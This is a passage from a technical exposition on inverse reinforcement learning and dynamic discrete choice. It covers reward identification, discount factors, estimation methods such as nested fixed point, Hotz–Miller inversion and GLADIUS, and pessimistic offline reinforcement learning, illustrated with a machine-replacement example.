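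An analyst would infer the shaped rewards in the table by using replacement as the reference action and mistakenly believing that replacing a worn machine in period 2 earns 3.2, perhaps because of a generous trade-in payment. This error is harmful because it varies with the state. An error of the same size in every state would be harmless, since it would make Φ constant across states. Setting the reference reward to zero everywhere also introduces a state-dependent error whenever the true reference reward varies across states.

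Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that, in models of firms that enter and leave a market, choices cannot separate the cost of entering, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value on leaving. Analysts often set the scrap value to zero. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found this biases predictions about changes in the dynamics or the discount factor. It credits Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) with extending the analysis to virtually any prediction that applied researchers make with single-agent models.

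Adding a known amount to some of the rewards is safe in those models. If the planner adds a subsidy to r̃, the sum is a shaped version of r plus the subsidy, so the predicted choices are right whatever Φ was. Many policy questions involve this kind of change. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes, which had varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a cut from past cuts. A tax cut of a known amount changes the reward for buying a car by that amount, once we can convert money into shock units. Raising the cost of one action by 10 percent is less safe, because the size of the increase depends on the original cost, which choices do not determine.

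*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* proves that whether the data determine a prediction does not depend on which valid normalisation is used. If the prediction varies among rewards that fit equally well, fixing a reference reward produces a single answer, but that answer comes from the assumption rather than the data. One can check a learned policy by planning again with several different functions Φ. If the recommended actions change, the recorded choices do not support them without outside knowledge of the reference reward.

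### Why choices do not reveal the discount factor

All of this assumes we know the person's discount factor, γ. In practice we don't, and the same formula shows why choices alone cannot determine it. With a reference action in place, we can go through the three steps with any γ from 0 up to 1, and each value gives rewards that reproduce the choices exactly.

For the worn machine in period 1, the log-odds of replacement are 0.486, and a fresh machine in period 2 is worth 0.573 more than a worn one. The inferred reward for keeping the worn machine is −0.29 if we assume γ = 0, 0 if we assume γ = 0.5, and 0.29 if we assume γ = 1. An impatient manager who dislikes worn machines and a patient one who likes them would therefore leave the same log. Rust had the same problem with Zurcher's log when he left the running-cost curve unrestricted.

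Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, count |S| + 1 missing restrictions. A reference action provides |S| of them, so we need at least one more. Most applied studies fix the discount factor at a value between 0.9 and 0.99.

The extra restriction can come from a pair of situations with the same immediate reward but different prospects. Any difference in the person's behavior between the two must be due to those prospects. Suppose we know that the machine's rewards are the same in both periods. Nothing follows period 2, so the choices there show that replacing a worn machine earns 0.2 more than keeping it. In period 1, the log-odds of replacing it are 0.286 higher than in period 2. Dividing by 0.573, the difference in future value between replacing and keeping, gives γ = 0.5.

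Abbring and Daljord give an example from American prescription-drug insurance. Patients in the data paid 25 percent of their drug costs until their total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full price up to $5,726. A prescription costs the patient the same at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 it leaves the patient closer to paying full price. Patients who buy less as they approach $2,510 are therefore taking future costs into account.

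Abbring and Daljord prove that one such comparison only narrows the discount factor γ to a set of separate values, finitely many if we exclude those very close to 1. Researchers had often assumed that it determines γ uniquely. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both explain the same difference in behaviour. The inferred worth of future states changes with the assumed γ, so caring a little about a large difference in prospects can look the same as caring a lot about a small one. Engine replacement is an easier case. Replacing the engine wipes out the effect of the previous choice, which makes the equation for γ linear and leaves at most one solution, provided that the prospects differ. But we would still need two mileages with equal running costs, which don't exist in a model where costs always rise with mileage.

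Magnac and Thesmar earlier proposed a restriction that always gives a single answer. It requires a combination of present and future rewards to be equal in two states. Abbring and Daljord object that it is hard to say when a real situation would satisfy this restriction.

Their own result still needs the reference reward, at least up to a constant. Hao and colleagues avoid this requirement by making an assumption about the shape of the rewards, such as that a crop's reward is higher when its market is more profitable. They apply this to fields in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who plant corn after corn about 40 percent of the time, the assumption limits the discount factor to between 0.681 and 0.848. The whole range is below the values that most studies assume, which suggests that 0.95 is not a safe default. But it comes from one group of farmers in one county and depends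 on a statistical model that sorts fields into types that aren't directly observed, so I wouldn't apply the numbers to other settings.

These methods also rely on knowing the distribution of the shocks. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's result that every discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the choices if the distribution can be almost anything. A person who gives extra weight to the present has two discount parameters, and *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that we then need at least two comparisons.

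### Watching people in several environments

Another way to separate present from future rewards is to observe two people who want the same things but differ in patience or circumstances. Suppose a second manager has the same rewards as the first but does not discount. As we saw earlier, in period 1 that manager replaces a worn machine 68.4 percent of the time, so the log-odds of replacement are 0.773, compared with 0.486 for the first manager. Since the rewards are the same, the difference of 0.287 must come from the extra 0.5 of weight on the future. A fresh machine in period 2 is therefore worth 0.573 more than a worn one, and we can calculate the reward gap without a reference action, as 0.486 − 0.5 × 0.573 = 0.2. Under the shaped rewards from the table, the second manager would replace the machine only 33 percent of the time, so we can rule those rewards out from the second manager's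 choices.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two people have the same reward but different known discount factors or dynamics, their choices determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether they do. Given each person's choices, the reward can be written in terms of that person's unknown state values. Equating the two expressions gives |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

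Real problems often fail the test because they include variables that the person's actions don't affect, such as weather, customer demand and share prices. Adding any function of the weather to the reward leaves everyone's choices unchanged. Rolland and colleagues show that, as a result, no number of people is enough to determine the reward when the state includes such a variable. In one of their examples, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. The model has 400 states, and two environments gave a rank of 552 where 799 was needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and investment), the same kind of data determined it exactly.

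A planner does not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the observed people would give the right policy in a new environment exactly when choices in that environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They state the result for softmax policies, but it also covers a planner without noise, because rewards that lead to the same softmax choices in the new environment differ only by potential shaping there and so have the same best policy.

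The investment model passes this weaker test. Data from two environments, with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04, were enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6. A grid in which wind pushes the agent around also passes. After four people had acted under different wind patterns, data from a fifth person added nothing. The inferred reward gave the right policy under a new wind pattern, even though it was not the true reward.

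For a planner more patient than the people in the record, the useful case is choices recorded in one environment under two discount factors. Rolland and colleagues prove that these are enough to plan for any third discount factor below 1 if one action can be taken before or after any other without changing where the process ends up. An action that leaves the state as it is would qualify. Keeping a machine would not, because keeping it and then replacing it leaves it fresh, whereas replacing it and then keeping it leaves it worn. The condition is not necessary, and planning for a new discount factor also worked on a grid that did not quite meet it.

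The hard part is finding two people who want the same things. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person whose environment changes over time, which only requires assuming that the person's tastes stay the same. The environments also have to differ enough, because we only have estimates of the choices and dynamics, and a small error can make a rank test appear to pass when it should fail. Showing that managers with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 behave differently, at the usual 95 percent level, takes about 400 first-period choices from each, but it would take about a million if their values were 0.5 and 0.51.

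## How is a reward computed from recorded choices, and does the computation succeed?

The identification results assume that we know every choice probability exactly. A real log contains only frequencies, and when there are many states, most states appear once or never. The methods below differ in how much computation they need to estimate a reward from such a log. Some solve the person's whole decision problem, others need only a model of the dynamics, and the most recent need neither. All of them rely on outside knowledge, such as the reward of a reference action or a simple formula for the reward.

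### Solving the decision problem for every trial reward

Rust estimated Zurcher's costs with the nested fixed point algorithm. Its inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for a trial reward, which gives the probability of each choice in every state. Its outer loop calculates how likely the recorded choices are under those probabilities and adjusts the trial reward to increase that likelihood.

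We can try one round on the two-period machine, with no discounting and a known reward of 0.2 for replacing. Suppose the log covers 100 machines in each of three situations. In period 2, managers kept 69.0 percent of the fresh machines and replaced 55.0 percent of the worn ones. In period 1, they replaced 68.4 percent of the worn ones. We try a reward of 0.5 for keeping a fresh machine, when the true reward is 1. Working backwards, we predict that managers keep 57.4 percent of fresh machines in period 2 and replace 61.2 percent of worn ones in period 1. The period 1 prediction is wrong even though our rewards for worn machines are right, because we have undervalued the fresh machine that managers get by replacing a worn one. The true rewards make this log about 50 times as likely as the trial rewards do, so the outer loop would move towards them.

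Rust assumed a formula for the reward with a few unknown numbers, such as a running cost that rises in a straight line with mileage, rather than searching for a separate reward at every mileage. If the formula is right, the error in those numbers shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, according to a comparison of methods in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026). This guarantee applies to the reward itself, but no amount of data corrects a wrong formula.

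The inner loop limits the method to small problems. According to Rawat and Rust, one round of successive approximation takes about |A| × |S|² operations. With Zurcher's 90 mileage bands and two actions, that is about 16,000. Adding two more state variables with 90 values each would raise it to about a trillion, unless most transitions were impossible and we could skip them. Policy iteration, which solves a system of linear equations in each round, needs only a few rounds, but each takes about |S|³ operations. The outer loop repeats this work for every trial reward.

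Su and Judd (2012) removed the inner loop by having an optimiser solve for the rewards and state values together, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. This is much faster, but the optimiser still has to solve for at least one unknown per state.

### Inverting the choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller (1993) computed rewards without solving the decision problem. Their conditional choice probability method uses the log-odds of the recorded choice frequencies to recover the rewards, much as the identification proof does.

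For the machine, we start in period 2, where the action values are just the rewards:

- For a fresh machine, the log-odds of keeping are log(0.690/0.310) = 0.800. Replacing earns 0.2, so keeping earns 1.000.
- For a worn machine, the log-odds of replacing are log(0.550/0.450) = 0.201. Keeping therefore earns 0.2 − 0.201, or about 0.
- The state values are 1.371 for fresh and 0.798 for worn, as before.

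In period 1, replacing a worn machine is worth 0.2 + 1.371 = 1.571. The log-odds of replacing are log(0.684/0.316) = 0.772, so keeping is worth 1.571 − 0.772 = 0.799. Subtracting the 0.798 that a worn machine is worth in period 2 leaves 0.001 as the immediate reward of keeping it. The true value is 0, and the difference is due to rounding. This calculation doesn't require trying out candidate rewards or working out what a manager ought to do.

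The frequencies themselves are uncertain. With 100 machines in each situation, the standard error of the period 1 estimate is about 0.28, which is larger than the 0.2 difference in immediate reward we are trying to measure. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 3,100 machines in each situation. An error in one period's frequencies can also affect the reward inferred for another period. If managers happened to replace 60 worn machines in period 2 instead of 55, we would infer a reward of −0.21 for keeping a worn machine in that period and +0.09 in period 1. Estimates for rare actions are less reliable, because small chance changes in a low frequency change its logarithm a lot, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Analysts therefore smooth the frequencies or fit a model to them.

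In a longer process, the value of an action depends on everything that may follow it. Hotz and Miller combined the inversion with simulations of what happens next, but those simulations also take a lot of computation when the state has many variables. Sometimes the structure of the problem makes them unnecessary. Replacing an engine leads to the same future whatever its old mileage was, so the difference in value between two states depends only on their probabilities of replacement. For the machine in period 2, the difference is log(0.550/0.310) = 0.573, and calculating it doesn't require looking further ahead. Economists call this property finite dependence.

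Even then, we need to know how likely each action is to lead to each state. If we wrongly estimated that a replaced machine is fresh the next period only 90 percent of the time, the inferred reward for keeping a worn machine in period 1 would fall from 0 to −0.06. In a small problem, we can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each state follows each action in the log. But Kang and colleagues consider a version of the bus problem with ten extra variables of about 20 values each, which gives around 10¹³ states, and a log could record only a tiny fraction of them.

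### Following the likelihood with a learned model

One response is to fit a model of the dynamics that generalises to unvisited states, then improve the reward estimate step by step. Each step requires computing how to change the reward so that the recorded choices become more likely.

The softmax rule gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If we slightly raise one reward, such as the reward for keeping a fresh machine, Q(s, a) rises in proportion to how often the person can expect to collect that reward after taking action a. V(s) rises in proportion to how often they can expect to collect it from state s before choosing an action. The likelihood of a recorded action therefore rises if the action leads to more of that reward than the trial policy would on average.

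With the trial reward of 0.5, a manager who replaces a worn machine in period 1 keeps the fresh one in period 2 57.4 percent of the time. A manager who keeps the worn machine has no fresh one to keep in period 2. Before the period 1 choice, the expected number of times a manager keeps a fresh machine is therefore 0.612 × 0.574 = 0.352. Each recorded choice contributes its difference from this expected number. The 68.4 replacements contribute 0.223 each and the 31.6 decisions to keep contribute −0.352 each, for a total of +4.1. The period 2 choices add 69.0 − 57.4 = 11.6. Both totals are positive, so the reward for keeping a fresh machine should go up.

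These expected counts depend on the dynamics, which an offline learner has to simulate. In 2023, Zeng and co-authors proposed a method of this kind that first estimates the dynamics from the log and then maximises the likelihood of the choices. Kang and colleagues describe it as a conservative version of Hotz and Miller's method. They report that Zeng and co-authors proved that it converges, but proved that it reaches the globally optimal reward parameters only when the reward is linear in those parameters. If the reward is a neural network, the search could settle on a suboptimal solution.

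If the model of the dynamics is poor, the method can still converge to the best reward for the wrong dynamics, as in the example with the 90 percent estimate. Kang and colleagues argue that the data needed to learn the dynamics grow exponentially with the number of state variables, which would leave the original difficulty in place.

### Why one recorded outcome is not enough

Another response is to use the recorded next states directly, without a model. For a trial function Q with log-sum value V, the Bellman error at a state and action is

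r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − Q(s, a),

where the expectation is over possible next states. It is zero everywhere when Q is correct. The log has only one next state s′ for each choice, so the obvious substitute is the temporal-difference error, r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a). Its average over next states equals the Bellman error, but as Kang points out, this no longer holds once we square it.

The average square of any random quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Only γV(s′) is random here, so

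E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (r + γE[V(s′)] − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′)).

On average, the squared temporal-difference error exceeds the squared Bellman error by γ² times the variance of the next state's value. A larger log gives a more accurate estimate of the average squared temporal-difference error, but it doesn't remove the variance term.

The variance depends on V, which we are fitting, so we can reduce the loss by assigning good and bad next states values that are closer together than they should be. A fixed variance would not matter, because adding a constant to a loss does not change where its minimum lies.

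Consider the unreliable supplier from the previous section, whose replacement parts leave the machine worn again half the time. Suppose the log contains equally many replacements of fresh machines in period 2, worn machines in period 2, and worn machines in period 1. We fit the choice frequencies exactly, then minimise the squared temporal-difference errors for replacement, whose reward we know. The true difference in value between a fresh and a worn machine in period 2 is 0.573. At the true values, the squared period 1 error still averages 0.573²/4 = 0.082. The squared errors are minimised at a difference of 0.382, a third too small. Even with unlimited data, we would infer a reward of 0.90 for keeping a fresh machine instead of 1, and 0.10 for keeping a worn one instead of 0.

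Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because two independent next states from the same state and action would solve it. The product of the two temporal-difference errors averages to the squared Bellman error, with no variance term. In a small problem, we see the same state and action many times, and averaging m next states before squaring divides the variance term by m. But in a large problem, a longer log mostly adds new states, so we have few next states to average for any one state and action.

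### Correcting the bias

Kang and colleagues estimate the unwanted variance and subtract it. They introduce a second function, ζ(s, a), that predicts the value of the next state. The best prediction is the average, and its mean squared error is the variance, so

squared Bellman error = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q)²] − γ² min over ζ of E[(V(s′) − ζ)²].

Subtracting a minimum over ζ is the same as adding the maximum of the negated expression, so the problem is to minimise over Q a maximum over ζ. The first part of the loss, the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices, determines the differences between action values within each state. The second part, the corrected squared Bellman error for the reference action, determines the level of those values.

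Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between a small update that improves ζ as a prediction of V(s′) and one that adjusts Q to reduce the corrected loss. At the end, it estimates the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). It never needs the probability of a particular next state. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, the variance is zero and ζ is unnecessary.

Gradient methods can get stuck when the loss has several low points. Kang and colleagues rule this out by proving that their loss L satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

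½ × (length of the gradient)² ≥ c × (L − lowest value of L), for some c > 0.

If the gradient is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so the loss is at its lowest value. The loss doesn't have to be convex, but it can't have a local minimum above that value. Global convergence here means that, within a region containing the starting point and the best solutions, the expected gap to the lowest loss on this log shrinks at a rate of 1/T in the number of steps T.

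A further theorem bounds the error in the estimated action values. If the class of functions contains the true Q, then with the best choice of step sizes the root-mean-square error is at most of order T^(−1/4) + N^(−1/2), averaged over the states and actions that the person in the record visits. The theorem does not directly bound the error in the reward or the policy.

The constant that converts the squared loss into a squared error in Q also matters, because it can be very large. If the estimate of Q is too high by the same amount C everywhere, the choice probabilities don't change and the Bellman error is only (1 − γ)C. The constant must therefore be at least 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 for γ = 0.95 and 100 million for Zurcher's 0.9999. Rawat and Rust use the same example to warn that a small Bellman error doesn't imply accurate values. They add that shifting every value equally doesn't affect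 the best policy, so the danger is smaller than this constant suggests for someone who only wants to choose well.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz proof also requires that small changes in the parameters can change the output at each recorded point independently of the others. A linear model meets this condition only if it has at least as many features as there are distinct points. Kang and colleagues show that sufficiently wide neural networks meet it with high probability.

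I think this requirement conflicts with the bias correction when states don't repeat, because it also applies to ζ, and a ζ this flexible can match any targets at the recorded points. If no state-action pair occurs twice, the best-fitting ζ equals V(s′) at every recorded point, so the estimated variance is zero and the loss is again the plain squared temporal-difference error. Removing the bias in a large state space requires some constraint that keeps ζ from fitting each individual outcome exactly.

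The constant c also varies. Judging from the lower bound in the paper's appendix, it shrinks roughly like 1/N² when every recorded state is different, so the N^(−1/2) rate is easiest to interpret when the same states recur.

### What the simulations show

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated bus problem with known rewards. Mileage runs from 1 to 20, keeping an engine costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacing it costs 5, and γ is 0.95. Keeping the engine adds 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of mileage with equal probability. Each trajectory lasts 100 periods, and the researchers used 80 percent of the trajectories for fitting.

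The table compares GLADIUS with the nested fixed point, the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and co-authors, and IQ-Learn, a popular machine-learning method. It gives the average percentage error in the reward over the states and actions that appear in the simulated managers' behaviour. The nested fixed point and the maximum-likelihood method received the true dynamics and the correct linear formula for costs, while IQ-Learn received neither.

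| Trajectories | Nested fixed point | Zeng and co-authors | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 114.13 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 113.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 119.18 |

At 50 trajectories, the first three methods perform about equally, given standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points. With more data, GLADIUS does better than two methods that are given the dynamics. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the weighting of the score, since most recorded choices occur at mileages of 5 or less, where GLADIUS is most accurate.

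A simpler reason may be that GLADIUS must be given the reward of one action. That action appears to be replacement, because with 1,000 trajectories GLADIUS's reward estimates for it are within 0.02 of −5 at every mileage. The other two methods had to estimate the replacement cost. Replacements made up about 43 percent of the choices in that test set, so GLADIUS was nearly certain to score well on almost half of it.

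If replacement was the reference action, the experiment also barely tests the bias correction. A replaced engine always returns to a mileage of 1, so at the true values the next state's value has no variance for the correction to subtract. The function ζ still matters for recovering the cost of keeping an engine, where the next mileage is uncertain.

The score does not reveal errors in rare states. With 50 trajectories, the test data contained no engine that was kept at a mileage of 10. GLADIUS estimated the reward for keeping an engine at that mileage as −13.7, but the true value is −10. The nested fixed point estimated −9.7, because the linear formula extends from lower mileages to this one.

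The same run shows why errors in the level of the action values matter less than errors in the difference between them. At a mileage of 1, the nested fixed point overestimated both values by more than 2, but its estimate of the gap between them was 2.20, compared with a true gap of 2.28.

Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant random variables to the state, without marking them as irrelevant in the algorithm's input. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS was 1.2 percent with 2 extra variables, 6.1 percent with 20 and 11.4 percent with 100. Methods that need a table of states cannot run at this size. SAmQ, which groups similar states, had errors close to those of GLADIUS with few extra variables: 1.8 percent against 1.2 with 2, and 2.8 percent against 2.5 with 5. It has no reported results for 20 or more.

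The convergence theorem does not explain this success. With 100 extra variables, virtually all of the 80,000 states used for fitting are different, so two actions give at least 160,000 outputs. The network for Q can't change these outputs independently, because it had two hidden layers of ten units, or roughly 1,200 parameters if each variable enters as a single number. The extra variables also had no effect on rewards or mileage, and a problem in which all 100 variables mattered would probably be much harder.

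### Reducing the problem to classification and regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) handles the two parts of the loss in separate stages. The first stage predicts the person's action from the state, an ordinary classification problem, and takes the logarithm of the estimated probabilities. As shown in the previous section, log π(a | s) is itself a reward that explains the choices. The second stage converts that reward into the one that agrees with our outside knowledge.

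That knowledge is the average immediate reward g(s) under some fixed policy μ, such as always taking the reference action. We then solve

W(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[W(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action that μ would choose in the next state. The reward is

r(s, a) = W(s, a) − Σ_b μ(b | s) W(s, b) + g(s).

For the machine, μ always replaces and g is 0.2. In period 2, W for replacing is log 0.310 − 0.2 = −1.371 when the machine is fresh and log 0.550 − 0.2 = −0.798 when it is worn. In period 1, W for replacing a worn machine is −0.380 − 0.2 − 1.371 = −1.951. W for keeping it is −1.152 − 0.2 − 0.798 = −2.150. The reward for keeping is therefore −2.150 + 1.951 + 0.2 = 0.001, the same as Hotz and Miller's inversion gives.

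The equation for W is linear, with no maximum or log-sum. It is the standard equation for evaluating a fixed policy, so existing software can solve it. One option is fitted Q-evaluation, which runs a series of regressions. Each regression fits a new W to the right-hand side of the equation, with the next state's value taken from the previous round's W. The previous W stays fixed during the regression, so the variance of the targets does not depend on the new W. This avoids the double-sampling bias without a second function.

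However, the rounds may not converge. Kang and colleagues quote Jiang and Xie's warning that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a one-dimensional class of functions that contains the right answer. The usual remedy is to assume completeness, meaning that applying the right-hand side to any function in the class gives another function in the class. The classification-and-regression analysis requires only approximate completeness and includes the shortfall in its bound.

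The paper's finite-sample guarantees for the recovered reward have separate terms for the error in the estimated choice probabilities and the error in W. For fitted Q-evaluation, the error in W has three sources: the failure of completeness, the limited sample and the limited number of rounds. Separating the terms is useful because an analyst can replace a weak classifier without changing the regressions.

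An earlier method, DeepPQR, used the same sequence of steps with one fixed reference action and a particular neural network. In experiments, the new method recovered rewards more accurately and was more stable when the reference action was rare or there were many actions. In a test with 20 actions, it combined the behaviour log with a separate sample of states and outcomes, which provided the average reward g. This improved on methods that used a reference action and the behaviour log alone.

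If we only want to compare policies under the manager's own dynamics and discount factor, we can skip the second stage and use the log choice probabilities as the reward, because potential shaping does not affect that comparison. In the machine example, replacing and then keeping has a return of log 0.684 + log 0.690 = −0.75 under this substitute reward, while keeping and then replacing has a return of log 0.316 + log 0.550 = −1.75. The difference is 1, the same as under the true rewards.

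### Confidence intervals

With 100 machines in each situation, the difference in the last calculation has a standard error of about 0.24. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 1.48. The whole interval is above zero, which supports replacing the worn machine first.

With many states, we would use flexible learners instead of counting, and the simple standard error would no longer be valid. These learners smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, which introduces a bias that can be larger than the random error. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* derives a correction that removes the leading part of this bias. It calculates how small errors in the estimated choice probabilities and dynamics change a policy's value, then uses the recorded choices and next states to estimate and remove their effect.

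The error of the corrected estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, and its distribution is approximately normal when n is large. The estimate's large-sample variance is the smallest that any regular estimator can achieve without further assumptions. These results hold for estimates of the value of a fixed policy, the coefficients of a simple summary of the reward, and the value a person would obtain if they adjusted their choices to a smaller set of actions.

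The intervals are valid only in large samples and only if the learners converge fast enough. The analysis treats the discount factor as known and assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability in every state. It covers the value of a policy, not how far that policy falls short of the best one. If we estimate the values of a hundred policies and pick the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, and an interval designed for a single fixed policy does not correct for this.

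### From the reward to a policy

A reward estimate that is accurate everywhere leads to a good policy. Suppose every estimated reward is within ε of the truth and we know the dynamics. Over H steps, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most Hε. The policy with the highest estimated return can be overrated by Hε, and the truly best one underrated by the same amount, so the chosen policy's true return is at most 2Hε below the best possible. In the two-period machine example, errors of up to 0.05 could reduce the return by at most 0.2.

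Kang and colleagues' bound doesn't guarantee this kind of accuracy, because it averages error over the recorded states and actions. An error at high mileage barely affects that average, but it can still mislead a planner who is considering running engines for longer than the recorded managers did.

Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues, in their Google Maps study, fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The 16 to 24 percent improvement was in the recommended routes, and it does not measure how close those parameters are to what travellers want.

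Kang and colleagues group the study with occupancy-matching methods, which look for a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the people in the record. They show that matching these frequencies controls only an average of the Bellman errors, so an error of +1 in one state can cancel an error of −1 in another. The policy may therefore reproduce recorded behaviour well while its action values, and any reward calculated from them, are wrong. IQ-Learn is also an occupancy-matching method, which is consistent with its reward errors staying above 100 percent however many trajectories it received.

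## Which policies can be learned when the record shows only some actions?

Harold Zurcher hardly ever ran an engine beyond 300,000 miles, so a planner who wants to know whether doing so would save money has to extrapolate. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. The log comes from the behaviour policy, but a different policy would reach other states and take other actions, where our estimates may be poor. The problem is easiest to study when the log includes rewards, as in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. When we have to infer the rewards from choices, errors in the inferred rewards add to the errors from distribution shift.

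### Two lucky repairs

Suppose a workshop has two repair methods, and each repair either works (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The log has 1,000 repairs by the first method, of which 600 worked, and two by the second, both of which worked. The second method actually works 30 percent of the time, so there was a 9 percent chance that both repairs would work. A planner who picks the method with the highest average in the log picks the second one, and earns about 0.3 less reward per repair, on average, than with the first.

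With ten rarely used methods of this kind, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one has a perfect record. Each method's average is an unbiased estimate, but picking the highest average favours methods that were lucky. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the same data determine both which method is chosen and the error in its estimate.

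A longer log does not solve the problem if the extra entries all record the common action. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for every log size of at least 500 entries, there is a decision problem in which the recorded person takes the best action more than 90 percent of the time, yet choosing the action with the highest average recorded reward still loses nearly 0.3 in expectation.

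The remedy is pessimism: subtract a penalty that shrinks with the number of observations N(a), then pick the highest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the penalty

b(a) = √(log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every average is then within b(a) of its true value. At δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.047 for the first repair method and 1.047 for the second. The penalised averages are 0.553 and −0.047, so we choose the first method. The second method would need 11 straight successes to overtake the first. At its true success rate, the probability of that is less than two in a million.

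To see what this guarantees, let a* be the best action, â the chosen one and r̂ the recorded average. If every average is within its penalty of the truth, then

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The middle step holds because â has the highest penalised average. The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty of the best action, however rarely the log contains the other actions. If we instead picked the action with the highest unpenalised average, the bound would be b(a*) + b(â), and b(â) can be very large.

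Pessimism can lead to a worse choice when the neglected action is the good one. If the second method worked 90 percent of the time, we would still choose the first and lose 0.3 in expected reward. The guarantee in this case allows a loss of 2.09, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no loss can exceed 1.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to H steps, with recorded rewards between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At step h it fits a regression that predicts r + V̂(s′), the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the recorded next state. It then subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) from the prediction and clips the result to lie between 0 and the largest total reward possible from step h onward, which gives Q̂(s, a). The learned policy takes the action with the highest Q̂(s, a), and that highest value becomes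 V̂(s) for the regression one step earlier.

The penalty has to meet one condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regression must be within Γ(s, a) of the true average of r + V̂(s′) for every state, action and step at once. Here V̂ is the algorithm's own estimate from the following step, so the condition concerns only errors made in a single regression. Whenever it holds,

suboptimality ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

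where the expectation is over the states and actions that the best policy π* would visit.

The proof resembles the one for repairs. Subtracting the penalty Γ makes Q̂ at most the true average of r + V̂(s′) and at least that average minus 2Γ. By the upper bound, the estimated value of the starting state cannot exceed the learned policy's true return. The learned policy picks the action with the highest Q̂, so V̂(s) is at least Q̂ at the best policy's action. By the lower bound, each step along the best policy's path then adds at most 2Γ to the gap between the best return and the estimate. The learned policy's return is therefore at least the best return minus twice the penalties summed along that path.

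For a concrete penalty, Jin and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s, a). The regression is then a ridge regression, and the penalty is

Γ(s, a) = β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), with Λ = Σ φφᵀ + I,

where the sum runs over the recorded states and actions at that step, and β is a constant times dH√log(2dHn/δ). If each state-action pair has its own feature, this reduces to β/√(N(s, a) + 1), much like the repair penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a similar count-based version that treats a pair missing from the log as if it had occurred once.

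With shared features, a state-action pair can have a small penalty even if it never occurs in the log. Suppose the value of keeping an engine is linear in mileage, and the log has 100 engines kept at 100,000 miles and 100 at 200,000. Ignoring the ridge term, the penalty is 0.10β at each of those mileages. At 150,000 miles, where there are no data, it is 0.07β, because the line is estimated most precisely midway between the two mileages. At 600,000 miles it is 0.64β. These penalties are reasonable if the relationship is linear, but they do not allow for it curving at high mileage.

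When the log covers the best policy well, the bound is of order d^(3/2)H²/√n. With ten features and ten steps, it drops below the maximum possible loss of 10 only once n exceeds 100,000, even if we set the unknown constant to 1 and ignore the logarithm. Jin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat the sum of the square-root terms by more than a constant factor. Any worst-case improvement must therefore come from reducing β, which grows with d and H.

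### Covering one policy or all of them

Coverage compares how often a policy would visit each state and action with how often the log contains them. For a policy π, let

C(π) = max over h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^b(s, a),

where d_h^π is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d_h^b is the same probability for the behaviour policy. Single-policy coverage means that C(π*) is finite, and preferably small, for the best policy. Coverage of every policy means that the largest C(π) over all policies is. Most early theorems required the latter.

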